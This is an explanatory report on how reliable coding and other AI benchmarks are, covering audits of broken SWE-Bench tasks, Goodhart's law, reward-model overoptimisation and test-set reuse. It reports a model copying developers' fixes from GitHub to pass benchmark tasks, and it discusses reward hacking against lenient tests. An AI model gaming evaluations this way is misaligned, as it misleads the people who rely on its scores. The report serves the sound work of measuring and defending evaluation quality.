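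In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and described an audit of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected these, ran the tests and studied earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

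Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had descriptions that left out requirements. The earlier audit had found the same two faults and called them narrow and wide. Other descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. A fourth group of tasks had tests that were too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it.

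### Scores above the ceiling

This report used OpenAI's counts to calculate a rough ceiling for scores on each benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, so a programmer who solved all 418 sound tasks and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. On SWE-Bench Pro, 72.6% of tasks are sound by the first count and 65.9% by the engineers' count.

Models have exceeded all of these figures. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so it failed only 22 or 23 tasks and passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos system card preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100%, and was not sure that an earlier Mythos model's 93.9% was possible. A score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro means passing about 587 tasks, including at least 56 of the 200 in the first count, or at least 105 of the engineers'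 249.

A model can score above a ceiling of this kind, because it can pass a faulty task. The 138 tasks that OpenAI selected include any that o3 failed only some of the time, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 faulty ones in other attempts. The 30 submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied solved, on average, 31% of the tasks with flagged tests. If a perfect programmer passed the 82 faulty tasks at that rate, the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified would be about 89% instead of 84%. Reviewers may also be too strict, counting a test as unfair because it rejects one reasonable solution, even though most programmers would choose the one it accepts.

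Lenient tests explain only some of the passes on SWE-Bench Pro. The first count classed 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, as having lenient tests, and the engineers classed 9.4%, about 69 tasks, that way. Even if the top model passed all of these, it must also have passed other tasks whose faults should make a correct solution fail, at least 26 by the first count or 36 by the engineers' count.

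Some models had looked up the answers. When Scale AI later checked one leading model's results, it found that the model had copied the developers' fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

However, faulty tasks cannot explain the whole rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The earlier model solved about 170 tasks, so it solved at most 35% of the 482 that the engineers did not call broken. The later model solved at least 70% of them, even if it also passed every broken task. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled. Copied or remembered fixes may have contributed to that gain, but bad tests did not. The rise on SWE-bench Verified, from 74.9% to 80.9%, is only 30 tasks and could have come entirely from the 82 faulty ones.

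### Tests that accept wrong solutions

A benchmark can have some tests that are too strict and others that are too lenient and still give a plausible average, because the two faults push scores in opposite directions. *TestJack* (2026) re-examined solutions that had already passed. On SWE-bench Verified, it rejected 61 of 805 passing solutions (7.6%), lowering the overall score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rejected 219 of 751 (29.2%), lowering the score from 51.4% to 36.4%. The share rejected depends on how demanding the extra checks are. Aggarwal and Hu cite another project, SWE-ABS, whose additional tests rejected about 20% of the passing solutions from the top 30 submissions on SWE-bench Verified.

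Real projects apply a higher standard than either set of tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports an experiment in which project maintainers judged whether they would accept the models' changes into their code. METR assumed that the maintainers would also have rejected every solution that failed the automated tests, arguing that human screening in 2024 had removed most of the unfair tests. OpenAI's audit weakens that assumption, so the maintainers might have accepted some solutions that METR counted as failures.

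### Checks on OpenAI's audits

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks that it audited. It had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, so in the first audit it was partly criticising its own work. The second audit covered SWE-Bench Pro, for which R&D World lists scores of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI published that audit in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

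OpenAI also had something to gain if others dropped SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its coding agent index in mid-June, because some models were copying answers from the projects' histories. With a different benchmark in its place, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code running the newer Fable 5 was still first, with 77.

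Other groups have checked the same benchmarks. Their counts differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Audit | Benchmark | Share of tasks | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Verified | 5–10% | Invalid tasks, estimated from 40 that the top five submissions failed |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | At least 16% | Faulty tasks among the 138 hardest for o3 |
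| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 23% | Overly strict tests in all 500 tasks |
| *One to More, More to One* | Pro | 15% | Tasks with published evidence of a fault |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | 27% or 34% | Broken tasks of any type among 286 suspicious ones |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | 35% | Overly strict tests in all 731 tasks |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro | 66% | Tasks that the makers repaired or removed |

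*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an Epoch AI report, gives the lowest estimate of invalid tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at 5% to 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain considered this relatively low. They found a higher rate among the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, judging 14 of the 40 they inspected (35%) invalid. The best models failed far more tasks then than they do now, so the same number of invalid tasks mattered less. Epoch AI still quotes the estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

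*One to More, More to One* (2026) excludes 113 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all based on an independent audit by a researcher named Kim. This count of faulty tasks is low because the paper removes only those for which someone has published specific evidence of a fault.

The Purdue University study by Aggarwal and Hu is the most useful check on OpenAI's claim that correct solutions fail, because it tests the claim by running code. Aggarwal and Hu gave two judges, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, only the task description and the tests. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, the judges flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. The flagged tasks were not simply harder, since among tasks that human annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the top 30 submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

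Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen only the test requirements that the task descriptions did not specify, and reran 2,186 solutions that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. In one pylint task, a user had asked the developers to move some stored data and had named the standard folder for it. All 30 submissions failed the original test, which required a different folder, and passed the loosened one.

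Looser tests also let through some wrong solutions, so the 61% is an upper limit. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failed solutions passed. Counting every newly passing solution on the flagged tasks as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's score and change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions. Doing the same for the unflagged tasks would add only 2 to 6.

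The highest count comes from the makers of SWE-Bench Pro, who repaired or removed 480 tasks to publish a cleaned version. This count is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 changes mainly concerned the grading software or the computer set-up, and 15 were rewordings that fixed no fault. The most common fault in the tasks themselves, found in 141 of them, was a test that required something the instructions did not mention.

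Dan and colleagues also tried adding the missing information to a task's instructions while leaving its tests unchanged. The task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions implied that the model should report "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". None of the systems they had tried on the original version solved it. After they added a clause saying that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems they then tested passed.

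## Why selecting for the score selects less and less for the capability

Chance and faulty tests both make a model's score differ from its capability, and they raise some models' scores more than others. This can change the ranking, which an equal increase in every score would not. Anyone who picks the model with the highest score is therefore selecting partly for error.

### Splitting the score into capability and error

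Manheim and Garrabrant describe the simplest form of this problem with an equation in which M is the score and G is the capability:

M = G + error

We can read G as the score the model would get on a perfect version of the benchmark. The error is everything else that moves the score, such as luck with the questions, leaked answers or a well-chosen prompt. We assume for now that the error averages zero and is unrelated to the model's capability.

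How much extra capability does one extra point of score then indicate? The best straight-line prediction of G from M has a slope of cov(G, M)/var(M), where the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. M is G plus something unrelated to G, so its covariance with G is just var(G). The variances of unrelated quantities add, so var(M) is var(G) + var(error). This gives

capability gain per point of score = var(G)/(var(G) + var(error))

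*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this is exact when capability and error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If capability is normal, it is approximately right for any sufficiently small error.

On a new benchmark, the models' capabilities might have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors one of 2 points. The formula then gives 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96, so nearly all of a model's lead is real. A few years later, the capabilities of the models that people still compare might have a standard deviation of only 1 point. If the errors are as large as before, the formula gives 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A model that scores 3 points above this group's average is then probably only about 0.6 points better than average.

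The table applies the formula to the best of 20 models, with an error of 2 points throughout.

| Spread in capability | Capability gain per point of score | Winner's expected lead over the average score | Part of that lead due to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.96 | 19.0 points | 18.3 points |
| 5 | 0.86 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Within any one row of the table, the last point of score is worth as much as the first. The last points on an ageing benchmark are worth less because the models being compared now fall in a lower row, where they hardly differ in capability. The standard error also shrinks near the ceiling, which helps somewhat, but errors from leaked answers or faulty items may not shrink.

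*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the overestimate of the top model the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. When models are equally good, error tends to raise the scores of those near the top of a leaderboard and lower the scores of those near the bottom. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and each new leader may have owed part of its lead to error.

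There is some evidence that the ratio of spread to error matters in practice. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examined how well a benchmark's ranking of small language models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, predicted its ranking of models with a billion. The ratio of the spread in scores to the noise correlated with how well the benchmark predicted the ranking (R = 0.79), but neither quantity did on its own. These models were all very small, so the result supports the general principle more than any particular figure for today's leading models.

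Even a slope of 0.2 is positive, so the top scorer is still the best guess for the most capable model. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* points out that, in a wide range of cases, selecting more strictly on a noisy measure keeps improving the true objective on average. Noise can explain why top scorers are less capable than their scores suggest, but explaining why pushing a score higher could make a model worse requires another mechanism.

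### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect of noise *regressional* Goodhart. It is the mildest of their four variants and the only unavoidable one, because any inexact measure produces it. The standard example in benchmarking is a leaderboard winner with an inflated score.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the score follows the capability over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. SWE-bench Verified has a similar limit at its rough ceiling of 84% to 89%. A higher score mostly reflects better programming below that range, but above it the extra points increasingly come from faulty tasks.

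*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise the score and thereby changes what it depends on. If a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, their marks rise on two tests, but marks on one become a weaker guide to marks on the other. Models that always put their answers in the required format may tend to be better at mathematics, because careful training produces both. A developer who trains a model only on the format will raise its score on a maths benchmark without improving its mathematics.

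*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with different goals. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A benchmark's organisers want to rank models by capability, but a developer wants first place and may, for example, submit many private versions of a model to a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists this selective reporting alongside training on data that includes the test items and tuning to the raters' preferences. It argues that as developers do more of this, the score "increasingly measures the optimization process itself".

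The variants often occur together. A developer who trains on leaked questions raises the score directly, acts against the organisers' interests, and may push the score into the range where the only questions the model still misses are faulty.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

When the link between score and capability breaks, the capability may stop improving while the score keeps rising (*weak* Goodhart), or it may fall (*strong* Goodhart). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes when each happens. It models the score M as the capability G plus an error unrelated to G, and examines what happens to G as selection narrows to the top 10% of candidates by score, then the top 1%, and so on.

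The result depends on how common very large errors are, which statisticians call the *tail* of the distribution:

- With normal errors and normally distributed capability, very large errors are so rare that selection goes on working. The correlation between score and capability among the selected candidates does fall towards zero, but slowly. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, it remains useful down to a selected share of about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the capability. For the young benchmark above, ε is 0.2 and the share is about one candidate in 270,000. For the old one, ε is 2 and the share is 88%, so the score is a poor guide almost from the start.
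- With exponential errors, whose tail is somewhat thicker, and a capability that has a maximum, selection stops working altogether beyond a certain threshold. Stricter selection then leaves the average capability exactly where it was.
- Power-law errors have a much thicker tail, like the distribution of wealth, in which a few values are enormous. If capability has a maximum, stricter selection first raises the average capability and then lowers it, until it is back at the average for candidates picked at random.

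The decline occurs in the power-law case because nearly all candidates that pass a very high threshold do so through an enormous error, which can lift a weak candidate as easily as a strong one. A weak candidate also needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, errors that exceed a higher minimum tend to exceed it by more. The weak candidates that pass may therefore have higher scores than the strong ones.

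This can happen even when the score correlates strongly with the goal before selection. For heavy-tailed errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting no more strictly than the top 49%, and that selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. But if capability has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes a better guide at the top, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an extremely capable candidate.

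*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four possible outcomes of increasingly strict selection and drops the assumption that error and capability are unrelated.

| Outcome | What happens under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score still correlates with the capability, which reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the capability still reaches its maximum |
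| Weak | The expected capability stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected capability falls to its minimum |

Their definition of "strong" is stricter than the 2024 paper's, which only requires a negative correlation between score and goal among the top candidates. The power-law case above, where capability falls back to the average, is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by theirs.

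For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the outcome is benign whenever capability varies more than the error, even if the two are related. Their formula for the capability gain per point of score is

(var(G) + c)/(var(G) + var(error) + 2c)

where c is the covariance of capability and error. On the young benchmark, this is positive whatever the relationship between them. On the old one, where the error varies more, it turns negative if the correlation between capability and error is below −0.5. That could happen if the developers of weaker models trained them harder for the test. A higher score would then indicate a less capable model, even though no error was unusually large.

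They also give an example of a strong outcome, in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for the score then selects for large errors, and the goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value.

Ordinary overfitting provides another argument for the strong form. When developers train a model on a fixed set of examples, its performance on new examples usually improves at first, then levels off, and can eventually get worse while its performance on the training examples keeps improving. This is common enough that developers routinely stop training early to avoid it. The training examples are a proxy for the new ones, so perhaps optimising any proxy hard enough will end up harming the goal it stands for.

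For benchmarks, this argument shows only that harm is possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that very large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which classical theory did not predict. Also, picking the best of a few dozen finished models puts much less pressure on the proxy than adjusting billions of parameters to fit it.

### Large errors when scores stop at 100%

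Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and if capability is also a percentage, the error cannot exceed 100 points in either direction. Strictly, then, neither can have a heavy tail, and results about scores going to infinity do not apply. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, acknowledge this limitation for their theorems, which are similar to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's. They suggest treating a bounded error as heavy-tailed in practice if it can be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

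A few large errors are enough to produce the same rise and fall. Suppose that of 1,000 models, 600 have a true capability of 80%, 300 have 85% and 100 have 90%. At each level, one model in a hundred has memorised the whole test and scores 100%. The rest score exactly their true capability.

| Models selected | Average true capability |
|---|---|
| All | 82.5% |
| Score of at least 85% | 86.2% |
| Score of at least 90% | 89.3% |
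| Score above 90% | 82.5% |

Selection works well up to a score of 90%. Beyond that, only the memorisers are left, and they are no better than average.

On a benchmark, it therefore matters whether the largest errors exceed the real differences between the models. Chance in the choice of questions rarely produces errors that large, because those errors are close to normally distributed, but copied answers can. The model that copied fixes from GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro lost 114 of its solved tasks, or 15.6 points out of 100 on the 731-task benchmark, when it could no longer copy them. An error of that size would decide the ranking among leading models that are a point or two apart.

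The answer also depends on what "capability" means. If it means value in real use, it may have no lower limit, since a model can do a great deal of damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that when the goal has a heavy tail but the measure does not, very large errors are cases in which the goal turned out terribly. For example, a model might score 97% and then delete a customer's database. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this part of their discussion speculative, because their theorems require error and goal to be independent, and in this case they are not.

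### The reward-model experiment of 2022

The best-known measurement of strong Goodhart in language models concerns reward models rather than benchmarks. Developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can score any new answer, and then use these scores to improve a language model. Studying what goes wrong is difficult because checking the true quality of so many answers would take a very large number of human judgments.

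Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They treated its scores as the truth, or *gold* reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

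Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers to a question and the answer with the highest proxy score is kept. In *reinforcement learning*, training gradually changes the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after optimisation. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. They defined the distance d as the square root of the divergence.

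The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, and two simple curves fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly it then declines. The reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

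Small increases in these distances can require much more optimisation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at about 1,400 answers per question, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy scored ten answers, the highest-scoring one was "A sponge", which had a fairly high gold reward. With a hundred answers, the highest-scoring one was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and it had a much higher proxy score but a negative gold reward. Individual questions do not follow the curve neatly, though. With 30,000 answers, the highest-scoring one was about a pothole and had a higher gold reward than the sponge.

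Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak gold reward, and more training data also helped. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's variants to interpret these curves. Simple noise would slow the rise but could not cause a decline, so they attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy might still give higher scores to longer answers when they were already far too long.

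### What later experiments found

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall but made it look less inevitable. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Their theorems imply that a light-tailed error unrelated to quality would not cause a decline. They therefore suspect that in the 2022 experiment, the answers the proxy overrated most tended to be bad. They could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

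Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n at which to stop.

That stopping point depends on how much the proxy has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. The same formula describes the gain from choosing among random draws from a normal distribution with limited information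 about which is largest.

Other researchers have tried to prevent the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, where the reward model is least reliable, and reports that quality continued to improve as n grew. Another approach is to favor high-scoring candidates without always picking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit.

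Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report the result most directly relevant to benchmarks in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used these judges to train other models to write. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of story pairs. But writers trained by judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501.

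The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set therefore did not show which would be more useful in training. But the gold judge was a model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference.

### Why a reward model is only an analogy for a benchmark

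*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, describes optimising for benchmarks as structurally similar to optimising for reward models, but does not claim that their failures share a single cause. Several differences suggest that it should be harder to optimise for a benchmark so far that the underlying capability declines.

A reward model gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything in its training data, and optimisation tends to find the texts it scores too highly. A maths benchmark compares each answer with a fixed key, so the model being tested has fewer ways to get points it doesn't deserve, though it still can through a leaked answer or a lenient test.

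The 2022 experiment also increased only the optimisation against the proxy, while the language model's underlying abilities stayed the same. A new commercial model is usually trained with more computing power, better data and better methods than the old one, all of which can raise its capability while its developer pursues a higher score. The new model could therefore be better than the old one even if pursuing the score did some harm.

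Gao and colleagues could see where the gold reward peaked because it was available for every answer in their experiment. There is no gold score for programming ability, so a developer whose model rises from 94% to 97% on a benchmark has to estimate from other tests whether its capability has risen, stalled or fallen.

The analogy is closest when developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that automated tests grade as pass or fail. Training can then find and reinforce incorrect solutions that pass the tests, much as it exploits errors in a reward model.

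## Reusing one test set many times

A developer can fit a model to a test set without training on it, because every score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and its organisers return only the percentage of correct answers. A developer who changes one submitted answer and sees the score rise by 0.01 percentage points has learned the answer to that question.

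Developers rarely overfit to a test set on purpose. They change a model's design, test it, and keep the change if the score goes up. Some of these changes improve the model in general, while others only happen to suit the 10,000 questions in the test, and the next version inherits both kinds. Arora and Zhang point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) that information about the test set also spreads between teams, because they borrow each other's published designs and code.

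Statisticians call a series of choices *adaptive* when each depends on earlier results from the same data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same problem in the empirical sciences. A researcher may pick the variables that look promising in a dataset and then test them on the same data, but the usual significance levels don't account for that selection.

### How large the error can get

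The error stays small if developers fix all their models before they see any scores. For one model and n questions, the probability that the score misses the true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With k models, the probability that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

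ε = √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n))

With 10,000 questions, the margin of error is 1.4 points for a single model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models at once. It grows slowly because the number of models, k, appears only inside a logarithm.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) leave out the constants and write this error as √(log k/n). They contrast it with √(k/n), the worst case when developers design each model after seeing the earlier scores. For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the two formulas give

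fixed in advance: √(6.9/10,000) = 2.6 points

adaptive, worst case: √(1,000/10,000) = 32 points

### An attack with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a competitor can produce an error that grows like √(k/n) without reading a single question:

1. Submit k sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the sets that remain.
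4. Submit these majority answers.

With 10,000 questions and 1,000 random sets, about 500 sets remain, and their average score is 50.4%. On a typical question, about 252 of the 500 are right. That is only two more than half, and chance usually moves the count by about 11, but this small advantage makes the majority right on about 57% of the questions. Choosing the best of the 1,000 random sets would give only about 51.6%. On new questions, the majority answers would still score 50%.

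The seven-point gain is about a fifth of the 32 points above because √(k/n) leaves out a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the gain.

Rounding the scores does not stop the attack unless the rounding is coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works if each published score is accurate to within 1/√n, which is one point in this example. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, published scores to five decimal places.

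Mania and colleagues note that the attack resembles an ordinary practice, in which developers combine the models that scored best into one system.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is an algorithm called the Ladder, which publishes only clear improvements. The organisers choose a step, say one point, and score each submission privately. If the new score beats the competitor's best published score by more than the step, they publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise they show the old best score again.

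A competitor then learns only that an unsuccessful submission was not a clear improvement. With a one-point step, they can see at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make. Random submissions would produce far fewer, because each record is harder to beat than the last. Among 1,000 random sets of answers, only seven or eight would beat all the earlier ones, even if the organisers required no margin. The competitor therefore has a handful of useful sets to combine instead of 500.

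The Ladder's worst-case error is about (log k/n)^(1/3), again without constants. That comes to 9 points in the example, and a million submissions would raise it only to 11. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(log k/n), or 2.6 points here. Hardt (2017) closed part of the gap in *Climbing a shaky ladder* by adding randomness to the algorithm. These guarantees cover only the best score so far, not every submission's score. They also weaken when one competitor opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

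Blum and Hardt recommend that organisers publish a new score only if it beats the old best by a step of about one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. On a saturated benchmark, this rule would hide many of the gains that developers now announce. If two versions of a model disagree on 2% of 500 questions, the step is about 0.6 points, so the organisers would not publish a gain of three questions or fewer.

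Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own rules, and the few swaps in the top ten were between entries too close to separate statistically. The Ladder therefore did little harm to the ranking, but the competition also had little overfitting for it to prevent.

### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

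The attack shows what a determined competitor could do. To find out what happens in ordinary research, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of object, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of very small pictures. The team drew new images from the original sources, copied the original labelling instructions, and tested old and new models on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

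Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
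| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the relationship between old and new scores well. Each extra point on the old test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, so later models lost the least accuracy on new images. Overfitting from reuse would have produced the opposite pattern, because developers of later models had more earlier results on the old images to learn from.

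A slope above 1 does not mean that the later models are more robust, because when a test becomes harder, a model near the ceiling loses fewer points than a weaker one. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and a normal distribution converts the difference into the probability of a correct answer. On that scale, all seven of the CIFAR-10 models they highlight fell by 0.42 to 0.47 units, and all eight ImageNet models by 0.31 to 0.36. The drops are nearly uniform, as expected if the new images were simply harder. This suggests that overfitting grew little, if at all, over the years, but Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it could have lowered every model's performance by about the same amount.

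### The dispute over why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the choice of images. For both the old and new ImageNet test sets, crowd workers selected the candidate images that matched a label. The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*, and images with a high frequency tend to be easy. The team built three new test sets of correctly labelled images from the same source, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third.

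The original images had an average frequency of 0.71, so the set with 0.73 should have been about as easy, but it wasn't. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the discrepancy to noise in the frequencies, each of which came from only about ten workers.

They explain the effect with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will also come up heads every time and look rigged, but more flips would eventually produce tails. The new candidate images were on average less clear than ImageNet's, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an ImageNet image. The same regression effect inflates the score of a leaderboard's winner.

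Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 workers. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones meant to match them. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Overfitting could explain some of this, but so could any other difference between the two sets of images.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

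Kaggle's competitions avoid this dispute because the company usually splits a single test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part decides the winner at the end. If they overfit, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. The largest of these drew 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were almost identical. In most of the 34, the average difference was within two points, and public scores were higher about as often as private ones.

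Five competitions had larger gaps, but one did not have a truly random split and the other four had very little test data. One of those four test sets came from the brain recordings of seven people, and the others had public or private parts of 90, 100 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting. MMLU meets that minimum, but SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond fall far short of it.

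Results for the best submissions are slightly less reassuring. Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top 10% of entries in the four largest accuracy competitions. Public scores were about a point too high in one competition, about a point too low in another, and accurate in the other two. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were also most common among the top entries and least common among teams' first submissions. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern, but similar models succeeding and failing on the same items could also contribute to it.

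### Why reuse does so little harm

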